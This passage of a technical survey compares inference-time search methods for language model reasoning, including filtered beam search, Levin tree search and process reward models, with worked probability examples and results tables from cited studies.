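If an answer has ten tokens, each with probability 1/2, the token-level coefficient is 2 and the sequence-level coefficient is 1,024. The known guarantees for best-of-N depend on the sequence-level coefficient, which can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. He et al. aim for a guarantee that depends mainly on the largest token-level coefficient.

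Their beam search cannot read the model's probabilities, so at every prefix it samples N next tokens and uses each token's share of the samples as its probability. It then keeps the b prefixes with the highest product of these shares. A final scorer chooses among the finished answers.

This procedure can overrate rare tokens. Suppose the right token has probability 1/100 at each of the first two positions, and N is 600. The right token comes up about six times at each position, so the right pair gets an estimated probability of about 1/10,000. The rest of the probability at the first position is spread over so many tokens that each one drawn comes up only once. Its estimate is then 1/600, although its true probability is less than one in a hundred million. If only two equally likely tokens can follow it, each of these wrong pairs gets an estimate of about 1/1,200. The wrong pairs fill the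 beam and push out the right one, although it is far more probable.

He and colleagues prove that, for problems of this kind, ordinary beam search loses the right answer at least half the time if N is at most one-sixteenth of the square of the token-level coefficient. With a coefficient of 100, that is 625 draws per prefix. The proof requires a coefficient of at least 50 and a vocabulary much larger than the coefficient's fourth power, which means well over six million tokens. No language model has a vocabulary that large, so the result describes an extreme case of a problem that real models have in a milder form.

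They discard any token whose share of the draws is below a threshold before ranking the prefixes. In the example, a threshold of 1/200 removes every token drawn only once or twice and keeps the right one about 94% of the time at each position. With this filter, the number of draws sufficient for each prefix grows roughly in proportion to the token-level coefficient instead of its square. It also grows with the square of the answer's length. The ideal threshold depends on the right token's probability, which nobody knows in advance, so the practical version uses 0.3 times the share of the most common token.

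### The assumption behind the guarantee

The guarantee for the filtered search assumes that, at every length, the right prefix is more probable than every other prefix of that length, by a minimum margin per token. This is much stronger than requiring the right answer to be the most probable text. On the small tree, the most probable text, at 0.36, begins with B, which is less probable than A, so the condition fails at the first token.

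Under this condition, greedy decoding also finds the right answer if it can read the model's probabilities, because each right token is the most probable one after the right tokens before it. This search needs the draws and the filter only because it has to estimate the probabilities by counting. He and colleagues show that their result for the version with a final scorer also holds under a weaker condition, in which fewer wrong prefixes than the beam width break the rule at each depth. Greedy decoding can then fail where a beam still succeeds.

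When the model prefers a wrong prefix, more draws do not help a beam that keeps the most frequent prefixes. In a counterexample from He and colleagues, the answer is a single token, and the model gives the right token probability 1/8 and a wrong one 7/8. A beam of width 1 keeps whichever comes up more often, so it drops the right token at least three quarters of the time for any N, and almost always when N is large. A beam of width 2 would keep both, but it would fail in the same way on a problem with two or more wrong tokens that are each likelier than the right one. Best-of-8 draws the right token at least once in 66% of runs, and the final scorer then chooses among the draws.

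The evidence on reasoning problems gives little support to the assumption, since Zenn and Geiping found that, among different answers to the same problem, probability and correctness had almost no correlation on average. The assumption is more plausible for routine calculation, where the correct next digit is often the most likely one.

The final scorer's error also limits the guarantee. The bound on the chance of a wrong answer includes 2 × √(C × e), where C is the sequence-level coefficient and e is the scorer's mean squared error. With C = 1,024 and e = 0.01, this term is 6.4, which makes the bound useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. He and colleagues prove that some problems incur a loss of this order, so a better proof could not remove the term. Returning the most probable surviving answer avoids this term, but makes the result depend even more on the assumption about likelihood.

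In their simulated experiments, He and colleagues define the right answer as the most probable one, so the theory's main assumption, about likelihood, holds by construction. The simulations therefore check the theory's calculations, but not whether that assumption is true of language models. The filtered search had its largest advantage when a single chain was right only 1% of the time, and nearly all of that advantage was gone when a single chain was right 30% of the time.

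They also tested a real model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 500 multiplications of 4 × 4 matrices, with N = 12, a beam width of 2 and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the final scorer.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens drawn per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 30.4% | 16,800 |
| Best-of-N | 33.2% | 16,800 |
| Ordinary beam search | 37.2% | 18,600 |
| Filtered beam search | 38.8% | 16,200 |

The filter solved eight more problems than ordinary beam search, with slightly fewer draws. Most of the gain over best-of-N came from beam search itself. The comparison may understate that gain, because a local model can produce all 12 draws from one prefix in a single run. But the sampling temperature was 1.3, which makes rare tokens more common and complete chains less reliable, so a lower temperature might have helped best-of-N.

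Widening the beam improved accuracy more than filtering did. Increasing the width from 2 to 8 raised ordinary beam search's accuracy from 37.2% to 53.6%, although it also needed more draws. At width 8, the best filter setting tested reached 55.0%, and the strictest lowered accuracy to 30.0%.

### Levin tree search

Levin tree search offers a guarantee that holds even when the right prefix is not the most probable one. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted it from a method that Levin published in 1973. It is a best-first search that always expands the prefix with the lowest value of

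depth / probability

where depth is the number of steps taken so far and probability is the model's probability for the whole sequence of steps.

The formula needs depth as well as probability. Suppose one branch has probability 1/2 and continues forever, with every later move certain, while the right answer has probability 1/4 and lies two steps down another branch. A search that always follows the highest probability never leaves the first branch. Dividing depth by probability gives the right answer a value of 8 and the fifth prefix on the endless branch a value of 10, so the search reaches the answer before that prefix.

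Orseau and colleagues prove that the search expands at most c = d/p prefixes before it reaches a solution with depth d and probability p. Every prefix expanded up to that point has a ratio of depth to probability of at most c, so its depth is at most c times its probability. The number of expanded prefixes cannot exceed the sum of the depths of the searched tree's endpoints. Since the probabilities of these endpoints add up to at most 1, that sum is at most c. The proof assumes only that the model gives the solution a probability above zero.

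In the example with ten steps of probability 1/2, the bound is 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 expansions. Sampling complete chains until one is right takes the same number of steps on average, because it takes an average of 1,024 chains of ten steps each. Orseau and colleagues prove more generally that the expected number of steps for repeated sampling is at most the length limit divided by the total probability of all solutions within that limit.

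When a problem has many solutions, sampling has the better guarantee. If 100 different correct chains of ten steps each have probability 1 in 100,000, sampling needs at most 10,000 steps on average, because the probabilities add up to 1 in 1,000. The bound for Levin tree search is based on only one solution, so it is a million expansions, though the search may finish much sooner.

When there is only one solution, Levin tree search needs fewer expansions in practice than its bound allows. In a tree with two equally likely moves at each of ten levels, it needs about 2,000 expansions, while sampling needs about 10,000 steps because it repeatedly regenerates the same beginnings. The bound for Levin tree search is also a maximum, while the bound for sampling is only an average. Both methods assume that the program can check whether an output is a solution.

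### Levin tree search on sampled steps

Pendurkar and Sharon (2025), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, applied the method to reasoning steps. They draw three steps at each prefix, remove duplicates and rank the results by depth divided by probability. The method needs no scorer, so the only computation for each step is generating it. They use the model's probabilities unchanged. Rescaling the three to add up to 1 would raise three unlikely steps from 0.01 each to 1/3, making each look as good as a step the model was fairly confident about.

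Sampling weakens the guarantee, because the best path may not be among the proposals. Pendurkar and Sharon prove that the bound still holds for finished texts in the sampled tree, and that the number of steps written is at most three times the bound. A finished text is any text that has reached its end, right or wrong, so the bound limits how long the search takes to produce some answer. A single ordinary chain also produces an answer, in as many steps as the answer is long.

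The bound is also too loose to be useful when steps are long. A tree with three proposals per prefix and ten levels has only 29,524 prefixes to expand, so the bound is informative only if a ten-step text has a probability above about 1 in 3,000. Ten short moves in a puzzle may be that probable, but ten paragraphs of mathematics are far less so.

Pendurkar and Sharon tested short moves on three tasks. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange blocks. In PrOntoQA, it produces a chain of logical deductions, and in the third task it sorts five numbers by swapping pairs. The main baseline was a depth-first search, which follows the best-looking step at each point and goes back only when it has to. On the first two tasks, the baseline needed an extra query to rate each step, and these queries counted towards its budget. Both methods stopped at the first finished answer. The table gives the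 accuracy for two of the four models.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, Levin | Llama 3.1 8B, depth-first | Llama 3.2 3B, Levin | Llama 3.2 3B, depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 moves | 33.3% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 11.1% |
| Blocksworld, 4 moves | 28.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| Blocksworld, 8 moves | 10.6% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Sorting | 47.0% | 47.0% | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| PrOntoQA | 70.4% | 49.0% | 27.8% | 18.8% |

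Levin tree search matched or beat depth-first search on every task with all four models. In separate tests with different budgets, depth-first search was slightly ahead at one intermediate budget on the four-move problems, because it reaches finished answers sooner. Beam search kept up on the two-move problems but fell behind on harder ones.

Pendurkar and Sharon also varied the temperature of the probabilities used for ranking, while keeping the temperature for writing steps fixed. On four-move problems with the 3B model and 20 seconds of computation, accuracy was about 8.5% at temperature 0.01, where the search behaves like depth-first search. It was between 10.5% and 12% at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, and about 2% at temperature 2, where the search spreads its effort almost evenly.

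They did not compare Levin tree search with drawing several complete chains and voting on the answer. According to Orseau and colleagues' analysis, that baseline is the most likely to match a search guided only by the model's probabilities. The experiments show that Levin tree search uses those probabilities better than committing to one branch early does, but not whether it is better than sampling.

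No search can do much better with these probabilities alone. If 1,024 chains are equally probable and one is right, every method has to try about 512 on average, even if it never repeats one. The perfect heuristic found the right chain with 20 proposals because it could tell, after each step, whether that step was right. Later versions of Levin tree search add information of this kind. According to *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026), some generate intermediate goals to guide the search, and others start new searches from promising points inside the tree.

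## How good the heuristic must be

With a perfect heuristic, search took far less computation than drawing complete chains, but real heuristics make mistakes. A search also uses its heuristic at every step, while best-of-N uses its final scorer once. The number of mistakes a search can tolerate depends on how often the model's own proposals are right. It also depends on how the heuristic is measured, because the usual measures can give conflicting results.

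### Measures of quality

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong candidate, in which the heuristic scores the right one higher. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC is the same quantity computed over all the right and wrong candidates in a test set, and pooling them can make a heuristic look better than it is. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four small models solve mathematics problems step by step and counted every step from the first error onwards as wrong. Ranking the steps only by their position in the solution gave an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, because wrong steps come late. Beam search compares prefixes of the same length, so position can't help it choose between them.

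The top-1 hit rate is the share of candidate sets in which the highest-scoring candidate is right. It is the measure closest to what a search does, but it depends heavily on how many candidates in each set are right. A random choice from six candidates succeeds 83% of the time if five are right and 17% of the time if one is. A set with no right candidate counts as a miss even for a perfect heuristic.

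A heuristic's correlation with final correctness shows whether prefixes with higher scores more often lead to a correct answer. Part of this correlation may only reflect that some problems are easier than others, as Zenn and Geiping found for the probability of a text. That part doesn't help choose between two prefixes of the same problem. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) remove this effect in *From Correctness to Utility* by measuring how much a prefix raises the success rate of a group of small models over starting from the problem alone.

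A heuristic is calibrated if, for example, 70% of continuations succeed among the prefixes it scores at 0.7. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), measures both calibration and the ability to tell prefixes apart. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. A calibrated heuristic can still be useless for choosing between prefixes, as when it gives every prefix the model's average success rate. A heuristic can also rank prefixes correctly without being calibrated. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that any increasing transformation of the true chance of success keeps the ranking and changes the calibration.

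A beam search needs only the ranking. Calibration matters when a program uses the scores themselves, either to add one to another, as Q\* does, or to decide how many candidates to draw. *Know What You Don't Know* found that leading PRMs often overestimate the chance of success. Rescaling the scores afterwards may not be enough. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), three rescaling methods helped little, while a scorer built from several reward models reached an average Brier score of 0.123, against 0.167 for a PRM retrained for calibration. A search can also avoid absolute scores. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) searches over versions of a coding agent by having a language model compare two at a time, and uses only the resulting ranks.

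### Deriving a threshold

Suppose the model proposes K next steps, each right with probability p, and the search keeps one. If all K are right, any choice works, and if all are wrong, none does. When the proposals are mixed, the heuristic picks a right one with probability q. The chance of a right step is

p^K + q × (1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K)

and a solution of ten steps succeeds with the tenth power of this. Best-of-6 writes the same 60 steps as six complete chains. The same formula then applies once, with a chain's chance of being right, p^10, in place of p. The table gives both methods a q of 0.9. Its last two columns give the q that a random choice of step achieves and the q that search needs to match best-of-6.

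| p | One chain | Search, six proposals per step | Best-of-6 | q of a random choice | q search needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 46% | 44% | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 62% | 83% | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 76% | 90% | 0.81 | 0.96 |

At p = 0.5, six complete chains almost never include a right one, so search does better even with a mediocre heuristic. At p = 0.9, the six chains usually include a right one, and best-of-6 has to choose correctly only once. Search has to choose from a mixed set at 47% of its steps, or almost five times per solution, and one wrong choice makes the answer wrong. It therefore needs a q of about 0.96.

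The same q can reflect different levels of skill, though. At p = 0.9, most mixed sets contain five right steps and one wrong one, so choosing at random already gives a q of 0.79. Choosing at random among the six complete chains gives a q of only 0.38, because most of them are wrong.

Pairwise accuracy allows a fairer comparison, but turning it into a q requires another assumption. The Bradley–Terry model, which Fu and colleagues use to turn comparisons into scores, gives each candidate a weight and makes its chance of winning proportional to that weight. If a right candidate has a weight of 9 and a wrong one a weight of 1, pairwise accuracy is 90%. With six candidates, the same weights give a 98% chance of picking a right one when five are right, and a 64% chance when only one is.

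With a pairwise accuracy of 90% for both methods and p = 0.9, search reaches 86% and best-of-6 reaches 75%, so the order reverses. Search would match best-of-6 even if its pairwise accuracy on steps were about 81%, because its choices are easier and it calls its scorer 60 times, compared with six for best-of-6. The case for search at high p therefore depends on how much less accurate a heuristic is on single steps than on finished chains.

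### Independent steps, no recovery, one prefix

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and independent of the others. If instead nine steps are certain and one succeeds 35% of the time, the chance of a complete chain is unchanged. The search then makes one real choice among six proposals, just as best-of-6 does, and both reach 83%. If the hard step succeeds only once in 1,024 attempts, both reach 0.5%. Concentrating the difficulty in one step removes both the penalty for repeated choices and the advantage of checking early.

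Real solutions seem to lie nearer to this case. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resampled the rest of a solution 50 times from each step and called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the same final answer by more than 0.1. Such steps were relatively rare, and the outcome was often nearly settled at the start. For Qwen3 models without long reasoning, the share of solutions with a better than even chance of a correct answer at every step rose from 25% to 39% as the model grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. With long reasoning, the smallest model's share rose from 24% to 61%. A heuristic can do little to improve those solutions.

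The second assumption, that a model never recovers from a wrong step, is roughly right for small models. Theron cut solutions off at their first error and let the model continue, on problems the model sometimes solved. The continuations reached the right answer 21.4% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, 13.4% with Llama-3.1-8B, 6.6% with Mistral-7B and 3.0% with Phi-4. In the example with p = 0.9, if the model repaired 20% of wrong steps, the success rate would rise from 62% to 68% for search and from 83% to 87% for best-of-6, so recovery alone would narrow the gap between them only slightly.

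Late rescues are also a minority among correct solutions. *PS-PPO* (2026) cut off Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions to 500 MATH problems partway through and finished each one 32 times. Of the solutions that had originally ended correctly, 16.9% had a success rate below 80% when cut off halfway, and 7.1% when cut off three-quarters of the way through.

The third assumption, that the search keeps a single prefix, makes each mistake as damaging as possible. A wider beam can keep the right prefix even when it ranks second, though it also gives wrong prefixes more chances to score well by luck. Hariri and colleagues note that the chance of success is the ideal score only when the search commits to one prefix and returns one completion from it. When the search keeps several prefixes, scoring each separately ignores what they share, and two prefixes with the same mistake in their first line are little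 better than one.

A search that can delete steps can work with a less accurate heuristic. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a value model that is one step late, so it scores each prefix by the chance of success before the prefix's last step was added. The model gives all proposals for the next step the same score, so a method that only moves forward gets no guidance. But once the search has taken a step, the scores of the following proposals show whether that step was good, and the search can delete it if it was not.

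Their algorithm, VGB, uses this delayed information. At each prefix, it randomly adds a step or deletes the last one. The weight for deleting is the estimated value of the current prefix, and the weight for adding is the average estimated value of its continuations. The two weights are equal when the value estimates are exact. If the last step was bad, a value model whose estimates reflect an error one step late gives the continuations a lower average than the prefix, so deleting becomes more likely.

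Rohatgi and colleagues also show how small errors grow when a method never revises earlier choices. In their example, a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a text is right if it contains no *c*. The value model is exact, except that it overrates texts ending in *a* by 10%. A method that picks letters in proportion to their probability times their value then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After 100 letters the mix of texts is still close to the correct one, but after 10,000 the two mixes barely overlap. Every text is right, so the error harms only variety.

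VGB provably avoids this growth if the value estimates are never wrong by more than a fixed factor and a program can score finished texts exactly. Its number of moves grows roughly with the cube of the text's length, while drawing complete texts can take exponentially many attempts. In experiments with small models and synthetic tasks, the gains mostly came with extra computation. The fixed-factor condition is also hard to meet. Estimating 0.02 for a prefix whose true chance is 0.001 barely changes a Brier score but is wrong by a factor of 20. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can succeed with only a limit on the absolute error.

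### The 90% threshold of 2024

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured a threshold by experiment. Their generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for 400 questions from the Spider collection and 300 from the harder Bird collection, and Python programs for 500 GSM8K problems. They compared three methods:

- Re-ranking is best-of-N with five programs.
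- Iterative correction has the model revise its best program for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search extends the best partial program by one clause or line, has the model complete each new version, and scores the completed programs. A new line gets the highest score of any completion that begins with it.

Chen and colleagues first simulated the scorer, which they call the discriminator, with a program that returned each answer's true score with probability τ and the inverted score otherwise. For answers that are simply right or wrong, τ equals pairwise accuracy if a tie counts as half correct. When τ was 0.8 or lower, tree search did worse than the other two methods on all three collections. At 0.9 its accuracy rose sharply and it began to beat them.

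Scoring many completions explains some of this. If a line has five wrong completions, a discriminator with τ = 0.8 gives at least one of them a perfect score 67% of the time, and one with τ = 0.9 does so 41% of the time. When one of five programs is right, a discriminator with τ = 0.9 picks it only 75% of the time.

With a perfect discriminator, tree search beat re-ranking by 76.2% to 71.0% on Spider, 29.3% to 27.0% on Bird and 73.0% to 64.1% on GSM8K, where the test used only 100 problems. Only the Spider gain was statistically significant. Tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower. On Bird, with CodeLlama-13B as the discriminator, tree search took 296 seconds per question and re-ranking took 17. In 296 seconds, re-ranking could have drawn and scored about 85 programs instead of five, so the threshold at equal running time may be higher than 0.9.

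Few real models reached 90% at the time. The table gives the models' pairwise accuracy. In the last two rows, the discriminator also saw the result of running the program, and programs that failed to run scored zero.

| Discriminator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
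| CodeLlama-13B with results | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with results | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

GPT-4-Turbo's hit rate on GSM8K was only 59.8%, below its pairwise accuracy, largely because many sets contained no right program. Even a perfect discriminator reached only 64.1% with re-ranking, so about 36% of the sets had none. GPT-4-Turbo picked a right program in about 93% of the sets that had one, including sets where every program was right.

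Tree search with real discriminators brought no significant gain over re-ranking. When the discriminator was GPT-3.5-Turbo with results, tree search solved 66.0% of Spider questions and re-ranking solved 67.0%. On GSM8K, tree search solved 51.0% and re-ranking 47.6%, but the tree search figure again comes from 100 problems. Chen and colleagues also examined 28 Spider questions that re-ranking got right and tree search got wrong when both used a CodeLlama-13B trained as a discriminator. In 17 of them, the discriminator had preferred a wrong program. In the other 11, the search had stopped before finding a right one.

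Chen and colleagues left GPT-4-Turbo out of these full runs because of its cost, so they never tested the only model above 90% on GSM8K as a guide. The threshold also applies to judgements of finished programs. The search completed every program before judging it because language models had struggled to judge partial ones in preliminary tests. The experiment shows how sensitive tree search is to errors, but the 90% figure comes from tests with one algorithm, one generator and five samples.

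### How well newer models judge unfinished work

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, tested how well value models pick the best next segment of a partial solution, which is the judgement a stepwise search needs. They sampled several possible segments, estimated each one's chance of success from rollouts, and checked how often a value model gave the best segment its highest score. One kind of value model returned a number directly, and the other reasoned in text first.

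| Candidates | Random choice | Direct score | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

These figures are lower than q would be, because choosing the second-best segment counts as a miss even when it is nearly as good as the best. Even so, 71% between two candidates is far below the level that search needs in the example with p = 0.9. Increasing the direct scorer from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters barely reduced its error, but reasoning scorers did improve with size.

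A strong general model can be a less accurate heuristic than a small model trained for the task. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the chance that Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, would correctly finish a partial solution. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt included the smaller model's size and average success rate. A reasoning scorer that started from Qwen3-8B-Base and was trained on actual outcomes had an error of 0.051. GPT-5 can follow the mathematics, but it has to guess what a much weaker model will do next.

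The text of a step may also reveal little about its effect. Du and colleagues describe two steps in one geometry solution where the model suspects an error and starts checking. The first left the chance of reaching its final answer unchanged, while the second, which found a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out consequential steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the rollouts. Training a model for the task brought it close to that limit on solutions that ended wrong, but not on those that ended right. A heuristic may therefore be better at detecting mistakes than decisive insights.

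The model's stated confidence is an even worse guide. Theron had the models state their confidence after every step, and at the first error it averaged between 95% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position, its AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561, which is close to guessing. The model's internal state may contain more information than its text. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), simple classifiers trained on internal activations could predict a correct outcome from the first few reasoning tokens, even with problem difficulty balanced. However, predicting whether one solution will succeed is easier than choosing among several continuations of it.

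Theron also calculated how accurate an outside monitor must be if it flags suspect steps and prompts the model to reconsider. Flagging a real error helps and flagging a sound step does harm, so the monitor breaks even when the share of its flags that are correct equals

harm on sound steps / (gain on errors + harm on sound steps)

When told to re-examine steps flagged as doubtful, Qwen2.5-7B gained 15 points on steps that were wrong and lost 5.8 on steps that were sound, so it broke even if 28% of the flagged steps were wrong. Mistral-7B gained 2.5 points and lost 11, so it needed 81%. A search that discards a flagged prefix entirely loses more from each false alarm, unless it has an equally good prefix in reserve.

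The strongest models are better at judging whether steps are correct. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,860 steps in solutions that leading models wrote to recent olympiad problems. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps, so a judge that approves every step gets 50%. GPT-5 reached 86.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an open PRM, reached 57.6% with 7 billion parameters and 55.8% with 72 billion. The weakest judges approved nearly every step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes this partly to training data, in which correct steps can outnumber wrong ones even in failed solutions.

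Most searches have relied on PRMs rather than on larger models like GPT-5, whose accuracy takes more computation. Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B's balanced score, the harmonic mean of the same two accuracies, from 61.5 to 74.6 by letting it reason for longer. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements brought no meaningful gain. A search that makes 60 judgements per problem would therefore need long reasoning for each one. The large models could also read the whole solution, whereas a search has to judge a prefix.

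*TCS-BENCH* (2026) tested frontier models on 300 proofs from research in theoretical computer science. When one model critiqued another's finished proofs, its critiques separated correct from incorrect proofs with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that, even in finished proofs, verifiers struggle with flaws that are visible only in the argument as a whole, and a prefix contains only part of that argument.

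For a rough comparison, suppose that in the ten-step example the heuristic has a pairwise accuracy of 71% on steps, like the reasoning scorer, and the final scorer has 87.5% on finished chains, the middle of the range for proofs. The Bradley–Terry calculation then gives success rates of 61% for search and 71% for best-of-6 at p = 0.9, and 2% for search and 0.3% for best-of-6 at p = 0.5. The two accuracies come from different models and problems, and with a single hard step search would lose its advantage at p = 0.5.

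## Whether a wider search can do harm

So far the comparison of search with best-of-N has kept the number of candidates fixed. With more computation, a search can draw more proposals for each step or keep more prefixes. A larger candidate set is more likely to contain a right step, but it also contains more wrong ones, any of which may mistakenly get a high score. Wide beams made translations worse because the score was higher for texts that were too short. A score for reasoning is meant to track correctness, so a wider search can do harm only through the score's errors.

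### Falling behind repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling as the number of finished chains increased. Their beam search keeps b prefixes, draws eight proposals for each and ends with b finished chains. Repeated sampling draws b independent chains. The generators were the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and DeepSeekMath models, and either a value model or a PRM guided the search.

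With one finished chain, search beat sampling, and on GSM8K search with the PRM led by more than 20 points. That lead was gone by 16 chains, and at 32 search trailed by about 5 points. On MATH500, sampling overtook search with the value model at four chains. At 32 chains, sampling led search with the value model by about 20 points and search with the PRM by nearly 30.

Search fell furthest behind on hard problems. With DeepSeekMath, the value model and 32 chains, it trailed by 3.1 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 23.9 on the hardest. When Yu and colleagues left the hardest level out of the training data, search trailed by 32.8 points on that level. Search should help most on hard problems, because sampling rarely solves them.

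These figures measure coverage, and no trained scorer turns all of it into accuracy. The chains that a beam search finishes often share their early steps, so they tend to be right or wrong together. This lowers coverage, but the chain a scorer finally returns isn't necessarily wrong more often.

Comparing the methods at equal numbers of finished chains has the opposite bias, because it favors beam search. Beam search generates about eight proposals for every step it keeps, so when it led by 20 points at one chain, it had generated roughly eight times as much text as sampling. At equal tokens, sampling would have had about eight times as many chains, and its lead in coverage at the larger sizes would have been wider.

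As the beam widened, the coverage of search kept rising, though more slowly than that of sampling. However, coverage sometimes fell when Yu and colleagues kept the beam at eight prefixes and increased only the number of candidates.

### How much of the failure is selection

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined runs with the value model, a beam of eight and 64 candidates per step. They sampled 4 completions from every candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called a candidate valid if any completion reached the right answer. If a step had no valid candidate, they attributed the failure to generation. If there were valid candidates but the beam kept none of them, they attributed it to selection. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures.

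That share is probably too high, because a prefix needs only one success in 16 to count as valid. Suppose each of the 64 candidates has a 1% chance of leading to the right answer. At least one will almost certainly count as valid, so the step counts as a success for generation. But 28% of the time, none of the beam's eight prefixes will be valid, and the step will count as a failure of selection even though all the candidates were equally good and no scorer could have chosen better.

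Stronger evidence comes from a test by Yu and colleagues, who sampled up to 256 first steps for each problem and checked whether each scorer's top-ranked steps included a valid one. With more candidates, a perfect selector kept improving, while the real scorers improved slightly, levelled off or got worse.

They tried two remedies, both of which rely less on the scorer's ranking of prefixes:

- Random selection turns the scores into probabilities and draws the prefixes to keep, so a low-ranked prefix has some chance of surviving. A temperature controls how much the scores matter.
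- A single rollout completes each prefix once and has the same scorer rate the finished chain. The search then uses that rating alone or mixes it with the prefix's own score.

Random selection kept a valid prefix more often in every setting. On MATH, the gain was 2.8 points at temperature 0.1 and 6.1 points at temperature 10. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, as estimates of a chance of success should, then at temperature 10 the best possible score gives a prefix only 11% more weight than the worst. The choice was then almost random, yet it still did better than the value model's top eight. This may be because the top eight resemble one another more than a random eight do. Replacing the prefix score with the rollout gained 1.7 points on MATH, but mixing the two lost up to 0.8 points.

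Yu and colleagues measured only whether each selection kept at least one valid prefix. They did not report whether the whole search solved more problems with either remedy.

### A formula for the widest useful search

In March 2026, Dalal and colleagues offered a general explanation of why widening a search could do harm. They treat each candidate's score as its true quality plus Gaussian noise, with the same standard deviation s for every candidate. Only one of the n candidates is right, and its true quality is higher than that of the others by D.

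The best score among many noisy ones is usually too high, because the maximum picks out lucky draws. The highest score among the n − 1 wrong candidates exceeds their true quality by roughly s × √(2 ln(n − 1)), while the right candidate has only one draw and gets no such bonus on average. Setting the bonus equal to D gives the largest useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + exp(D² / 2s²)

The limit is about 2.6 candidates when D equals s, 8.4 when D is twice s, and 91 when D is three times s. Small improvements in a scorer would therefore allow a much wider search. In the paper's experiments, a beam of width k draws k proposals for each prefix, which gives k² candidates. The largest useful width is therefore the square root of the limit.

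Dalal and colleagues tested widths of 1 to 4 on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects including mathematics, medicine and logic. They used two heuristics, perplexity and a PRM that rated the latest step. The table shows the share of questions solved, averaged over subjects.

| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
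| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The perplexity heuristic gave no gain with Qwen and a loss of 5.4 points with Llama, while the PRM gave gains of 3.4 to 8.9 points. The loss with Llama is only about one and a half times its standard error, if the two results are independent. The difference between the two heuristics is more convincing because it appears with all three models.

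The experiment doesn't show whether search with the PRM was worth its computation. A beam of width 4 generates 16 proposals at each step, about 16 times as much text as one chain, but Dalal and colleagues did not run best-of-16 or a majority vote over 16 chains for comparison.

The results do not test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure D or s, which they say are not directly observable. They inferred the width limits, 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM, from the accuracies themselves. Accuracy with the PRM was still improving, or recovering from a dip, at the widest beam they could run, so they did not observe a turning point for it.

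They also looked at 25 questions that a single chain answered correctly and a beam of width 4 answered wrongly. In every case the beam's answer had the higher perplexity-based score. But a search for high scores usually finds a higher-scoring answer than a single draw, whether or not that answer is right, so this is weak evidence of what caused the errors.

### Equal noise cannot make a wider choice worse

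Random noise alone does not make a wide search harmful, as the formula seems to imply, if each new candidate is as likely to be right as the others. Suppose each candidate is right with probability p, independently of the rest. Right and wrong candidates have Gaussian scores with the same standard deviation s, but the mean is higher by D for right ones.

At any score y, the likelihood ratio compares how often right and wrong candidates get that score. Dividing one Gaussian density by the other gives

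exp(D × (y − m) / s²)

where m is the midpoint between the two means. The ratio rises with y, so the higher a candidate's score, the more likely it is to be right. Call that probability r(y).

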